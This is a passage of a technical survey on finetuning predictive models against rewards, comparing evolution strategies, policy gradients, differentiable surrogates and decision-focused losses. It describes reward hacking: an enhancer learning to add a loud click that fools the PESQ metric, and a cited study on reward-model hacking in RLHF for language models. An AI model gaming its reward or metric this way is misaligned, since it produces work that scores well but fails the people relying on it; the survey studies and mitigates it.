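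Their explanation is that random perturbations in a space with billions of dimensions have almost exactly the same length, so moving away from a good model harms every copy by nearly the same amount. Subtracting the average score removes this shared loss, and the remaining differences show which directions are better. Moving a small step towards only the best copy also improved the model, but less than averaging all 30. The team saw the same pattern in a 60,000-parameter image classifier trained from scratch with 16 copies.

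Small predictors may need larger populations than language models. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared populations of 16 and 64 copies on mathematics problems. Using 16 copies instead of 64 lowered the final training reward by 0.035 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but by only 0.003 for one with 3 billion. They suggest that larger pretrained models have more small weight changes available that improve reward. If so, a detector with a few million parameters could be harder to finetune with 30 copies than a language model, even though it has fewer parameters to search.

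Most of the compute in ES goes to forward passes. Dailey and colleagues' language-model runs used 30 copies, 800 problems and 500 generations, which makes 12 million answers. A predictor needs only one pass per output, and ES saves memory because it doesn't store what backpropagation needs. But a backward pass takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes, so running 30 copies takes about as much as ten ordinary gradient steps on the same data. This makes ES hard to justify when the score has a usable gradient.

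### Drift and forgetting

The random part of each update also accumulates. Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown with ES and with GRPO, and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable under GRPO but fell by about 10% from its peak under ES, and it kept falling after Countdown accuracy had levelled off. After 500 steps, the ES model had moved about 1,000 times as far from the reference model as the GRPO model had.

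Hoy and colleagues explain the distance as a random walk through directions that don't affect the reward. If η is the step size and T the number of generations, the squared distance is about

η² · d · T / N

The formula gives a distance of 87 after 100 generations and 173 after 400 for their model, which has 4 billion parameters and was trained with η = 0.00075 and N = 30. They measured the same distances. Nearly all of the movement was therefore random, even though the model had learned its tasks. After ES had trained the model on four tasks in turn, its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8%, while training with GRPO had raised it to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, however, the model's score rose 2.2 points with ES and fell 1.3 points with GRPO.

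Ba and colleagues reply that drift needn't cause forgetting. Their ES models moved 41 to 44 times as far as the GRPO models but mostly kept their other skills, and undoing most of the smaller parameter changes had little effect on the trained task. They attribute the result of Abdi and colleagues to overfitting on a small training set. Much of their evidence for ES is how often at least one of 32 sampled answers is correct, which is of little use for a predictor. On single answers, ES caused little forgetting, but GRPO did better. The average score over five tasks outside training changed by +0.1, +1.5 and −0.5 points for their three main models under ES, and by +0.7, +2.3 and +0.9 under GRPO.

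Moving the weights in a direction that doesn't affect the reward can still change predictions on inputs that weren't scored. If a developer scores a detector only on daytime photographs, ES can't correct a random change that makes it worse at night. Using more copies and stopping early should help, since doubling N or halving T in the formula halves the expected squared distance. A developer can also subtract a penalty from each copy's score for the squared difference between its predictions and the reference model's on a separate, varied set of inputs. This is the KL penalty for Gaussian outputs of fixed width, and ES can use it without making the predictor random.

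## When can a differentiable stand-in replace the reward?

Evolution strategies and policy gradients use only the value of a reward, so they have to find out by random trials which way to change a prediction. A predictor often has a cheaper option. Its output is a smooth function of its parameters. If the reward is also a smooth function of the output, the chain rule gives the direction of improvement without any sampling:

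∇θ r(x, f(x; θ)) = Σᵢ (∂r/∂yᵢ) · ∇θ fᵢ(x; θ)

The sum runs over the model's outputs. The factor ∂r/∂yᵢ is the change in reward per unit change in output i, and ∇θ fᵢ is the gradient of that output with respect to the parameters. Backpropagation computes the whole sum in one backward pass. Ordinary training is the special case in which the reward is the negative squared distance from a label. A language model can't use the formula directly, because its sampled words are discrete and can't be changed by a small amount.

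The more outputs a model has, the more draws a differentiable stand-in saves compared with a policy gradient. Suppose a reward is equally sensitive to each of the 10,000 cells of a weather map. A policy gradient can estimate every cell's slope from one draw of small Gaussian noise, but each estimate has a standard deviation about 100 times the slope. The policy gradient would need about 10,000 draws to reduce the error to the size of the slope.

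Many rewards have no useful gradient, either because they come from people or because they are metrics that stay flat under small changes. Developers can then replace the reward with a differentiable surrogate r̂ and maximise

r̂(x, f(x; θ)) − λ · ‖ f(x; θ) − f₀(x) ‖²

where f₀(x) is the reference model's prediction. The second term is optional. It is the squared distance that the KL penalty becomes under Gaussian noise of fixed width.

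A surrogate needs the right slope as well as roughly the right value. Adding 0.01 · sin(1000y) to a reward changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10. Training also moves the predictions, so the slope has to be right for outputs the original model never produced, and most of the successes and failures of surrogates depend on whether it is.

### Smoothing a metric by hand

The oldest approach is to write a smooth function that resembles the metric. Object detectors, for example, often train on generalised IoU,

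GIoU = IoU − (area of C outside both boxes) / (area of C)

where C is the smallest box that encloses both the predicted and the labelled box. Suppose both are squares 100 pixels wide and the prediction lies 150 pixels too far to the left. The boxes don't touch, so the IoU is zero and stays zero if the prediction moves one pixel closer. C is 250 pixels wide, of which 50 are empty, so the GIoU is −0.200. One pixel closer, it is −0.197, which gives training a direction to follow. But GIoU still differs from a metric with a threshold of 0.5. It gives as much credit for raising the overlap from 0.80 to 0.85 as for raising it from 0.48 to 0.53.

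Soft ranking does the same for metrics that depend on order. The rank of item i is one plus the number of items with higher scores. Replacing each yes-or-no comparison with a logistic function gives

soft rank of i = 1 + Σⱼ σ( (sⱼ − sᵢ) / τ )

where the sum runs over the other items, sᵢ is the score of item i and τ sets the amount of smoothing. Take two posts with scores of 0.33 and 0.30. With τ = 0.01, their soft ranks are 1.05 and 1.95, and raising the lower score to 0.32 changes them to 1.27 and 1.73. With τ = 0.001, the soft ranks are almost exactly 1 and 2, but the slope has practically vanished. The developer has to choose between a faithful surrogate and one with a usable gradient.

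*MetricOpt* (Huang, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) reports results for several relaxations of this kind. The area under the precision–recall curve is high when a classifier ranks true cases above false ones. On a small image dataset, ordinary training reached 84.6% on this metric, and a relaxation designed for it reached 94.2%. A relaxation of a different ranking metric also reached 94.2%, so training on ranking at all seems to have mattered more than matching the exact metric. In object detection, a relaxation of average precision gave a smaller gain, from 74.2% to 75.7%.

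### Networks that imitate a metric

When a metric is too complicated to smooth by hand, or its code is unavailable, a developer can score many outputs with the metric and train a network to predict the scores. Much of this work concerns speech enhancement, the removal of noise from recordings. A typical enhancer is a predictor, since it returns one cleaned recording for each noisy one. The usual metric is PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), a 2001 telephone standard that compares a recording with the clean original and estimates the average rating listeners would give it.

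In *Learning with Learned Loss Function*, Fu, Liao and Tsao (2019) trained a network to imitate PESQ, froze it, and finetuned a pretrained speech enhancer by backpropagating through it. The average PESQ score rose from 2.47 to 2.57, and 15 listeners significantly preferred the result. Training the same type of enhancer on a hand-built smooth version of PESQ gave 2.48, with lower intelligibility. The imitation network helped for only a few updates, after which its predicted scores kept rising while the true PESQ scores fell.

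Fu, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *MetricGAN*, dealt with this by retraining the imitation network throughout. Let ŷ be the enhanced speech, y the clean speech, Q the true metric scaled so that 1 is the best score, and D the imitation network. Training alternates between two losses:

L_D = ( D(y, y) − 1 )² + ( D(ŷ, y) − Q(ŷ, y) )²

L_enhancer = ( D(ŷ, y) − 1 )²

Minimising L_D fits the imitation network to the metric on the enhancer's latest outputs. Minimising L_enhancer then changes the enhancer so that the score the imitation network predicts for its outputs moves towards 1. The imitation network only has to be accurate near the current outputs, because it gets new data before the enhancer has moved far. The table gives average scores on 2,000 noisy recordings. STOI measures intelligibility on a scale from 0 to 1.

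| Training | PESQ | STOI |
|---|---|---|
| None (noisy speech) | 1.628 | 0.702 |
| Absolute error against labels | 2.033 | 0.753 |
| Random changes to parameters, scored by PESQ | 2.098 | 0.743 |
| MetricGAN with PESQ | 2.133 | 0.760 |
| MetricGAN with STOI | 2.025 | 0.768 |

The method in the third row is closely related to evolution strategies. It came within 0.04 points of MetricGAN on PESQ, but it needed to start from a pretrained enhancer and was very sensitive to its settings. Listeners again preferred speech from the enhancer trained on PESQ to speech from the one trained on absolute error. *MetricGAN+* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) later raised MetricGAN's PESQ score by 0.3 points, to 3.15, on VoiceBank-DEMAND, a standard set of noisy recordings.

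An imitation network that scores one output at a time can't stand in for a metric computed over a whole dataset. MetricOpt instead uses a small network that predicts the metric from the model's parameters. A detector has too many parameters to use as input, so Huang and colleagues froze it and added 128 adjustable numbers that rescale and shift its internal features. They ran many short finetuning runs, measured the metric at a few points in each, and interpolated between them. They then trained the network to predict the metric from the 128 numbers. To finetune a new model, MetricOpt tries small random changes to these numbers, concentrated around recent gradients of the ordinary loss, and scores each change with the trained network. This is a small evolution strategy that doesn't have to run the detector on a dataset to score each change.

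Average precision rose from 74.2% to 77.8% with the ordinary loss, and from 75.7% to 78.3% with the relaxation of average precision. In the classification tests, MetricOpt raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 84.6% to 95.7%. A control that continued ordinary training of the adjustable numbers and kept the version with the best measured score reached 90.8%, so more than half of the gain didn't require a surrogate. Pinto and colleagues contrast MetricOpt with their own policy gradient, which uses the real reward but requires a model that can sample.

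### Differentiating through a decision

Sometimes a prediction matters only because a program uses it to make a decision. Decision-focused learning trains the predictor on the outcome of that decision. For example, a navigation program might choose between two routes that will actually take 30 and 32 minutes.

| Forecast | Route 1 | Route 2 | Squared error | Chosen route | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
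| A | 31.5 | 31 | 3.25 | 2 | 32 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 164 | 1 | 30 |

Forecast B has 50 times the squared error of forecast A, but a driver who follows it arrives two minutes sooner because forecast A's small errors reverse the ranking of the routes.

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, call the extra cost the SPO loss. Let c be the list of true costs, ĉ the predicted costs, and w a decision, written so that its total cost is c·w. If w*(c) is the cheapest decision for costs c, then

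SPO(ĉ, c) = c·w*(ĉ) − c·w*(c)

The loss is 2 for forecast A and 0 for forecast B. Its gradient is useless, because the loss stays at 2 until the predicted order changes and then drops to 0. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore proposed a convex surrogate,

SPO+(ĉ, c) = max over w of [ (c − 2ĉ)·w ] + 2ĉ·w*(c) − c·w*(c)

SPO+ is never below the SPO loss. Setting w = w*(ĉ) inside the maximum gives the SPO loss plus 2( ĉ·w*(c) − ĉ·w*(ĉ) ), and this extra term can't be negative because w*(ĉ) minimizes ĉ·w over all feasible decisions w. The maximum over all decisions is at least as large as the value at w*(ĉ).

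In the example, SPO+ simplifies to max(0, 2 − 2g), where g is the predicted time for route 2 minus the predicted time for route 1. SPO+ is 3 for forecast A and 0 for forecast B. Where SPO+ has a gradient, it is 2( w*(c) − w*(2ĉ − c) ), so each training step needs only a solver that finds the best decision for a given list of costs. For forecast A, 2ĉ − c is 33 minutes for route 1 and 30 for route 2, so the solver chooses route 2, although route 1 is faster. The gradient is therefore +2 for route 1 and −2 for route 2. A gradient descent step of size 0.25 changes the forecast to 31 minutes for route 1 and 31.5 for route 2, and the program now chooses route 1.

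When the true costs are uncertain, SPO+ can favour the wrong decision. Suppose route 1 is 2 minutes faster on 60% of days and 10 minutes slower on the rest. On average it is 2.8 minutes slower, so route 2 is the better choice if nothing distinguishes the days in advance. The average SPO+ loss is

0.6 · max(0, 2 − 2g) + 0.4 · max(0, 10 + 2g)

which is lowest at g = 1, so the program takes route 1. Squared error gives g = −2.8 and the right choice. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that SPO+ leads to the best decision if the costs have a continuous distribution that is symmetric about its mean, along with some technical conditions. The costs in this example are lopsided. *Geometric Identification in Predict-Then-Optimize Learning* (2026) describes later guarantees for SPO+ that also rely on symmetry, and a newer surrogate by Wan and Liu that needs no solver during training and has its own proof of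 consistency.

Squared error also leads to the best decision here in theory, since the best route depends only on the average costs. Decision-focused training can do better when the model is too simple to predict those averages everywhere. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve has to be wrong somewhere, and squared error puts the line close to the largest values, while SPO+ fits it more closely where two options cost about the same. In simulated road networks, Elmachtoub and Grigas found that a linear model trained with SPO+ chose better routes than a random forest, a much more flexible predictor, even when the true relationship was highly nonlinear. However, Liu (2026) notes in *Decision-Focused Learning* that a model that can represent the true relationship may learn more slowly with decision-focused training than with ordinary training, because the decision discards much of the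 information in each label.

The resulting predictions may also be useless for anything else. In the two-route example, SPO+ is zero for any predicted gap of at least one minute, so a forecast that is off by ten minutes can have the same loss as a sensible one. *Decision-Induced Ranking Explains Prediction Inflation and Excessive Turnover in SPO-Based Portfolio Optimization* (2026) examines a similar problem in finance, where training with SPO+ led to inflated predictions and excessive trading. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest mixing in some squared error to keep the predictions reasonable.

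Researchers have since proposed many other surrogates. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) compared eleven methods on seven problems. Liu lists several newer losses and PyEPO, a software library that implements the common ones. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) extends SPO+ to decisions that allow for errors in the predicted costs.

Sierra Leone's government distributes free medicines to women and young children every quarter. In *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*, Chung, Bayoh and colleagues (2026) forecast demand at each clinic and allocated stock to minimise the expected shortage. They first tested the system in 5 of the country's 16 districts, chosen at random, and estimated that patients there received 19% more of the allocated products than they would have without it.

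The decision-aware part of the system gives more weight in training to clinics that are likely to run short. This lets the team use a random forest, which can't be trained with the chain rule. But the new system also cleaned the data, shared information between clinics, and replaced a spreadsheet that forecast demand from a three-month average. The 19% is therefore an estimate of the effect of all these changes together, not of decision-focused learning alone.

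### How the gradient finds a surrogate's errors

Suppose the true reward is −(y − 12)², the reference prediction is 10, and the surrogate is slightly too generous to high outputs:

r̂(y) = −(y − 12)² + 4(y − 12)

Gradient ascent on the surrogate first moves the prediction from 10 to 12, and the true reward rises from −4 to 0. At 12 the true reward is flat, but the surrogate still has a slope of 4, which comes entirely from its error. Gradient ascent therefore over-optimises, moving the prediction on to 14, where the true reward is back to −4. The surrogate rises the whole way, from −12 to 4.

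A surrogate can be wrong in far more directions when the model has thousands of outputs. Following the surrogate's gradient can exploit these errors, much as researchers create adversarial examples by following a classifier's gradient to a small change in an image that makes the classifier confident in the wrong answer. Fu, Liao and Tsao gave this explanation for their enhancer's falling PESQ scores, since the frozen imitation network had not been trained on the kind of speech that the updated enhancer produced.

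A metric can also differ from what people prefer, and training on an accurate surrogate then reproduces the metric's flaws. de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, trained an enhancer only on torch-pesq, a hand-built differentiable version of PESQ. The enhancer scored 3.82 on the real PESQ, compared with 2.78 for the same network trained on squared error and 1.97 for the noisy recordings. But it added high-pitched artefacts, and ten audio experts rated its output below the unprocessed recordings.

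In a second experiment, the team rewarded the network for both high PESQ and distortion, to expose loopholes. The network learned to put a very loud click at the start of each recording. The click disrupts PESQ's volume matching between the two recordings, and a later step multiplies the click itself by zero. The team then found that replacing the first audio sample of each noisy recording with the number 666 raised its average PESQ score to 3.46, which would have ranked fourth on a public leaderboard in June 2024.

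They also optimised the audio samples of six recordings directly, without a network. The torch-pesq score rose from 1.89 to 4.40 and the real PESQ score from 1.91 to 3.76, but the score on POLQA, the standard that replaced PESQ, fell from 3.46 to 2.73. For some recordings, the real PESQ score eventually fell too while torch-pesq kept improving, so the optimisation was exploiting small differences between the two versions.

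Few developers would train on PESQ alone. *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving it less weight is safe, by comparing three versions of an enhancer that differed in the weight on torch-pesq alongside the usual losses. The enhancer is diffusion-based, so it isn't strictly a predictor. SI-SDR measures how closely the output matches the clean signal, in decibels. The last row gives each version's strength in a Bradley–Terry model of choices by 12 audio experts.

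| | No PESQ term | Medium weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| PESQ | 2.91 | 3.56 | 3.73 |
| SI-SDR | 19.4 | 13.2 | 7.7 |
| Listeners' preference | 0.534 | 0.371 | 0.095 |

PESQ ranks the three versions in the reverse of the listeners' order. The strengths imply that listeners would choose the version without PESQ over the high-weight version about 85% of the time, and over the medium-weight version 59% of the time.

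The team also tested SEMamba, an enhancer whose usual training losses include one from a MetricGAN-style imitation network. Adding this loss raised PESQ from 3.35 to 3.42 on recordings similar to the training data but lowered it from 2.21 to 2.16 on a harder dataset. Listeners preferred the version trained without it (p = 0.03). This preference contrasts with the 2019 listening tests, perhaps because the earlier enhancers had enough room to improve that a roughly correct surrogate could help them, while the same surrogate can harm a predictor that is already good.

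### Reward models learned from people

If a metric doesn't reflect what people want, a developer can train the surrogate on people's judgments instead. A Bradley–Terry reward model is a neural network, so it has a gradient with respect to any numerical output it scores. The developer can use that gradient to train the predictor, without adding the noise that a policy gradient needs.

The speech study gives some evidence on whether such models are more reliable than PESQ. de Oliveira and colleagues also scored the enhancers with DistillMOS, a network trained partly on listeners' ratings. It ranked the three versions in the table in the same order as the experts on both datasets. But on the harder dataset it scored SEMamba slightly higher with the imitation loss than without it, 3.82 against 3.77, although listeners preferred the version without it. The enhancers hadn't been trained to raise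 their DistillMOS scores, so its agreement with the experts doesn't show that it would stay accurate if a model were optimised against it. Their earlier paper cites work that found similar problems with DNSMOS, another network that predicts listeners' ratings.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, argue that noisy human judgments and shortcuts, such as rewarding an answer for its length or style, can mislead the reward models used to train language models. Their reward model describes each answer by a small number of non-negative features, treats both the features and their weights as uncertain, and pushes most of them towards zero so that shortcuts count for less. They report that this substantially reduced over-optimisation. They tested it on language models, whose training usually uses only the reward model's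 scores. A predictor that follows the reward model's gradient is probably more prone to over-optimisation, because every step is a small adversarial attack on the reward model.

### Limiting over-optimisation

Early stopping is the simplest remedy. In the numerical example, a developer who measured the true reward during training would stop at 12. For SPO+, Elmachtoub and Grigas likewise recommend training on the surrogate, tracking the true SPO loss on separate data, and keeping the version with the lowest SPO loss. Early stopping requires enough measurements of the true reward to notice when it starts to fall.

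A **distance penalty** limits how far the prediction can move. Adding −λ(y − 10)² to the surrogate in the example puts the optimum at (14 + 10λ)/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the prediction stops at 12, and with λ = 3 it stops at 11. The best λ depends on the surrogate's error, which the developer doesn't know, so the developer also has to choose λ by measuring the true reward.

**Refitting** corrects the surrogate on the outputs the predictor currently produces, as in MetricGAN. This takes little effort when a program can compute the true metric, but much more when people have to judge each new batch of outputs. It also corrects errors only on the data used for refitting. SEMamba's imitation network trained alongside the enhancer, yet on the harder dataset it predicted an average PESQ of 1.75 when the true score was 2.16. Fu and colleagues also constrained MetricGAN's imitation network so that a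 small change in its input can't cause a large change in its score.

**Ensembles** average the scores of several surrogates, often with a penalty where the scores differ. If a second surrogate in the example has an error of −2(y − 12), averaging it with the first leaves an error of (y − 12), and the optimum falls from 14 to 12.5. Duan and colleagues note that ensembles of large reward models take a lot of memory and computation. Averaging also can't remove an error that all the members share, so ten networks that imitate PESQ perfectly would still reward the click.

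Fixing a loophole in the metric itself is possible but slow. De Oliveira and colleagues made torch-pesq almost immune to the click by changing how it estimates volume, and its scores still correlated at 0.97 with real PESQ. The high-pitched artefacts came from a different loophole.

Developers can detect shared errors by evaluating the finetuned model on measures that don't resemble the surrogate. Speech researchers often report three composite scores alongside PESQ, but each is calculated partly from PESQ. In the 2026 study, PESQ accounted for 59%, 69% and 91% of the variance in the scores' linear formulas, so an enhancer that exploits PESQ will tend to do well on all four measures.

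## How do the methods compare on one small problem?

Suppose a model has only one parameter, which is also its output. The output is currently 2, and the reward is 1 if the output lies between 3 and 4 and 0 otherwise. A small change in the output leaves the reward at 0, so the ordinary gradient is zero and training can't start. Each of the methods above offers a way round this, and the problem is small enough that we can calculate exactly what each one does.

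### One step of each method

Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of s = 1, so that y = 2 + ε. A draw earns the reward if ε lies between 1 and 2, which has a probability of P = 0.136. The policy gradient is

E[ R · ε ] / s = φ(1) − φ(2) = 0.242 − 0.054 = 0.188

where φ is again the standard normal density. The gradient is positive, so the output rises. ES gives the same 0.188, because noise on the parameter is noise on the output here.

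The simplest differentiable surrogate is a straight line fitted by least squares to the sampled outputs and rewards. Its slope is Cov(R, y) / Var(y), which is also 0.188.

Reward-ranked finetuning trains on the rewarded samples with squared error, so it moves the output to their mean, 2 + 0.188/0.136 = 3.38. A single round reaches the band. Both results assume that the program drops every group in which no candidate earned a reward, which is 31% of groups when each has eight candidates. If the program kept an arbitrary candidate from each of those groups instead, the output would move only to 2.89.

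The numbers agree because they all depend on the covariance of reward and noise. Since ε averages zero, E[R · ε] equals Cov(R, ε), which the policy gradient and ES divide by s. The line's slope is Cov(R, y)/Var(y) = s · Cov(R, ε)/s², which is also Cov(R, ε)/s. Reward-ranked finetuning moves the output by s · Cov(R, ε)/P, which is the gradient multiplied by s²/P. This is a gradient step on the log of the success rate, so it is larger when successes are rare. GRPO lies in between, since it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, 0.343, which gives 0.55 for a large group.

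Multiplying the reward by ten would raise the policy gradient to 1.88 but leave the output of reward-ranked finetuning at 3.38. Dong and colleagues list this insensitivity to reward scale as one advantage of their method.

### Where the methods part

With a step size of 1, the policy gradient brings the output to 3.03 after five updates and eventually to 3.5, the middle of the band. Reward-ranked finetuning reaches 3.49 in its second round.

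With the fitted line, the output also ends at 3.5, provided the developer refits the line to new samples around each new output. If the developer never refits it, the slope stays at 0.188, so the output enters the band on the sixth step, leaves it on the eleventh and keeps rising. At an output of 7, the line predicts a reward of 1.08, which is above the maximum possible reward, while the true reward is 0. Fitting a parabola to the original samples doesn't help, because it curves upwards and has no peak either.

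A surrogate that pushes predictions toward infinity isn't always harmful. *Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization* (2022) gives an example in which a program has to pick the better of two agents. A linear surrogate drives the two predicted scores to plus and minus infinity, but the program still picks the right agent because only the order of the scores matters. In the problem here, the band has an upper edge, so a prediction that keeps rising will overshoot it.

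DPO also overshoots. If each pair consists of a rewarded and an unrewarded draw from the original noise, the rewarded number is nearly always higher. With β/s² = 1, the loss is lowest at an output of about 5.

ES needs more samples than the policy gradient once the model has more parameters. Suppose the output is the sum of 100 parameters divided by 10. Noise of scale 1 on every parameter still gives noise of scale 1 on the output, and the average gradient still has a length of 0.188. But each copy's estimate also contains random movement in 99 directions that don't affect the output. Without a baseline, ES needs about 390 copies before the error in its estimate is as small as the gradient. The policy gradient needs about seven draws, because backpropagation computes exactly how each parameter affects the output.

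### Repeating the problem with less noise

With s = 0.25, the nearest rewarded output is four standard deviations away.

| | s = 1 | s = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a draw earns the reward | 0.136 | 0.00003 |
| Policy gradient, ES and slope of the line | 0.188 | 0.0005 |
| GRPO, large group | 0.55 | 0.095 |
| Output after one round of reward-ranked finetuning | 3.38 | 3.06 |
| Draws needed for a policy gradient error as small as the gradient | 7 | 32,000 |

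Reward-ranked finetuning and GRPO seem to do better, but their figures hold only if the program finds some rewarded samples. Even with 1,000 draws, it finds none 97% of the time. When that happens, all the rewards are zero and no method can learn from them.

One remedy is to let training adjust the noise. Silvestri, Berden and colleagues (2023) learn s along with the predictor in *Score Function Gradient Estimation to Widen the Applicability of Decision-Focused Learning*. In the small problem with s = 1, the average reward initially rises with s, so training would first widen the noise and then narrow it once the output was well inside the band. The team saw this pattern for some outputs in one experiment, where s grew slightly for about ten passes through the data and then shrank. If s starts at 0.25, however, the signal to widen the noise also depends on rewards that the program almost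 never receives.

### From one number to a large model

| | Policy gradient with output noise | Evolution strategies | Reward-ranked finetuning | Differentiable surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs from the reward | A score for each noisy output | One score per copy, which can cover a whole dataset | A ranking of candidates | A formula, or enough scored outputs to fit one |
| Needs from the model | Gradients of its outputs | Forward passes only | Varied candidates and ordinary training | Gradients of its outputs |
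| Noise grows with | Number of outputs and length of the episode | Number of parameters that affect the score | Number of outputs, as good candidates become rarer | No sampling noise, but more outputs need more data to fit |
| Cost of a step | One forward and one backward pass, and a reward for each draw | A forward pass over the data for each copy | K candidates and rewards per input, then ordinary training | One forward and one backward pass, plus any refitting |
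| Stays near the reference by | Penalty on squared distance between predictions | The same penalty, more copies, early stopping | Real labels in the training data | Penalty on squared distance, early stopping |
| Typical failure | Noise too narrow to find a reward, or so wide that it shifts the optimum | Random drift on inputs that the score doesn't cover | Averaging good answers into a bad one | Over-optimisation of the surrogate's errors |

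The fastest method depends on whether the model or the reward takes longer to run. A predictor with output noise can make 30 draws from one forward pass, because the noise is added after the model has run. ES needs 30 forward passes, one for each of 30 copies of the model. If the reward comes from a slow simulation, both methods need 30 simulations, and a surrogate that replaces most of them can save far more time than reducing the number of forward passes.

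### Tests on the same predictor

Several studies run at least two of the methods on the same predictor, but none seems to include reward-ranked finetuning.

*Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space* (Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, 2019) compares adding noise to a model's outputs with adding noise to its parameters. It tests both on linear regressors that received only the squared error of each prediction, not the label. The paper proves upper bounds on the number of rounds each method needs to reach a given average error. The bound for parameter noise grows with the square of the number of inputs, while the bound for output noise doesn't depend on the number of inputs. Output noise also did better in the experiments, learning faster than augmented random search, a close relative of ES, though more slowly than ordinary training on labels. It also outperformed augmented random search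 on an image classifier with 21,840 parameters.

The order reversed for simulated robots when episodes were long. The regressors were the most favourable case for output noise because they had a single output and no sequence of actions. Qiu and colleagues cite this analysis as a reason researchers assumed that ES couldn't finetune large language models, an assumption their own results contradict.

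**Policy gradients against surrogates.** *Scalable Decision Focused Learning via Online Trainable Surrogates* (Signorelli and Lombardi, 2025) has the broadest comparison. Its predictors estimate unknown quantities in a planning problem, such as the weights or values of 50 items that might go into a knapsack. In another problem, called the covering problem, the planner buys sets of items to meet an unknown demand. The table gives each method's regret, which is how much worse its plans are than plans made with perfect knowledge, and how many times it solved the planning problem per training example.

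| Training method | Unknown weights | Unknown values | Unknown capacity | Covering problem | Solver calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 1.78 | 128.6 | 7.77 | 3.06 | – |
| Policy gradient | 1.40 | 35.4 | 4.30 | 1.05 | 143–359 |
| Surrogate fitted once (best of four shapes) | 1.76 | 127.8 | 7.80 | 0.75 | 250 |
| Neural surrogate, refitted | 4.85 | 545.1 | 7.20 | 3.87 | 31–43 |
| Gaussian process, refitted | 1.04 | 75.1 | 3.45 | 1.18 | 30–42 |
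| SPO+ | – | 13.8 | – | – | 85 |

The policy gradient beat ordinary training on all four problems, but needed hundreds of solver calls per example. SPO+ was far better on the one problem that met its assumptions. Learned surrogates were erratic. One that was fitted once gave the best result on the covering problem, but a different shape of the same surrogate had a regret of 813 when the values were unknown, more than six times that of ordinary training.

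Refitting alone wasn't enough either, since the refitted neural surrogate did worse than ordinary training on three of the four problems. The Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, was much more reliable. When that uncertainty is high, the program calls the real solver, takes a policy gradient step and adds the solver's result to the surrogate's data.

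Silvestri and colleagues explain why a surrogate fitted once can mislead. In their example, an outcome has two equally likely values, and the best prediction overall is 5.5. Fitting a separate bowl-shaped curve around each value and averaging the curves moves the best prediction to 3.5. Smoothing the true loss with Gaussian noise leaves the best prediction at 5.5.

Signorelli and Lombardi also tested a staircase-shaped cost that is flat between steps, much like the reward in the small problem. With 64 outputs, the policy gradient had a regret of 39.8 and the Gaussian process 5.6. With 512 outputs, the regrets were 271.8 and 0.3. The test favours the Gaussian process surrogate because its data always include the true label, where the cost is lowest. Squared error is also lowest at the true label, so a developer wouldn't need either method for this task.

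**Sampled gradients against gradients through a simulator.** If a controller runs in a differentiable simulator, a developer can add noise and average the simulator's gradients instead of using only the rewards. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) shows that this fails when the reward function has jumps. In the small problem, every sample's gradient is zero, so their average is also zero, although the true slope of the average reward is 0.188.

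A common way to combine the two estimates gives more weight to the one with less variance. This is the worst choice in the small problem, because the wrong estimate has no variance. In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) therefore check whether the gradients vary as much as the rewards imply they should. With s = 1 and their default setting, the gradients would need a variance of at least 0.16 to pass. They have none, so the program returns to the policy gradient. With s = 0.25, the samples would usually contain no rewards and neither the rewards nor the gradients would vary, so the check would pass.

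In tasks with friction or a bouncing ball, the simulator's gradients and the variance-weighted mixture both stalled, while the version with the check kept improving. But on three standard simulated robots, a careful variance-weighted mixture did well without any check. On one of them, a hopping robot with stiffened contacts, the mixture did best, followed by the policy gradient alone and then the simulator's gradients alone.

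### When is each method the sensible choice?

Changing the loss is enough when the developer knows how much to penalize each error and the penalty has a usable gradient. In the small problem, a developer who knows where the band lies can use 3.5 as the training label. Silvestri and colleagues used a policy gradient to reduce regret by 45% in a production problem where making too much and making too little had different costs. They compared it only with ordinary training, which aims at average demand. A squared error that weighted the two mistakes differently might have achieved part of that gain without sampling.

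The original loss is sometimes enough. Signorelli and Lombardi point out that training on decisions loses its advantage as the predictor becomes accurate, if costs are linear in the unknown quantities and those quantities don't affect which decisions are allowed. The advantage can persist if a wrong prediction leads to a plan that someone has to repair at extra cost.

A hand-built surrogate such as SPO+ is the natural choice when the problem meets its assumptions. *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients* (Gupta and Huang, 2024) provides a surrogate for problems with linear costs and a model too simple to fit the data, and its approximation error shrinks to zero as the number of samples grows. A learned surrogate makes sense when each reward is slow or expensive to obtain, as with slow simulations or human judges, and the developer has the resources to refit the surrogate and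 check it against the true reward.

The policy gradient suits predictors with few outputs and a reward that is quick to compute for each prediction, especially if the reward is flat or jumps. A developer may first need to train on labels so that the predictions are close enough to some rewarded outputs for the noise to reach them.

Reward-ranked finetuning is a good choice when a stronger model, a search or a codebook can supply good candidates, and when good answers to similar inputs lie close together. It also works with rewards that only rank the candidates.

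ES is worth the extra compute when the score covers a whole dataset or a long sequence of actions, or when the developer can run the model but can't backpropagate through it.

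## What has been achieved with object detectors?

Reward finetuning has raised detection scores more in models that output boxes as tokens than in detectors that return coordinates directly, because the token-based models can sample several sets of boxes for the same image. Most of this work uses a version of the task metric as the reward, which doesn't always match what people want when they look at the boxes.

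### Scoring a set of boxes

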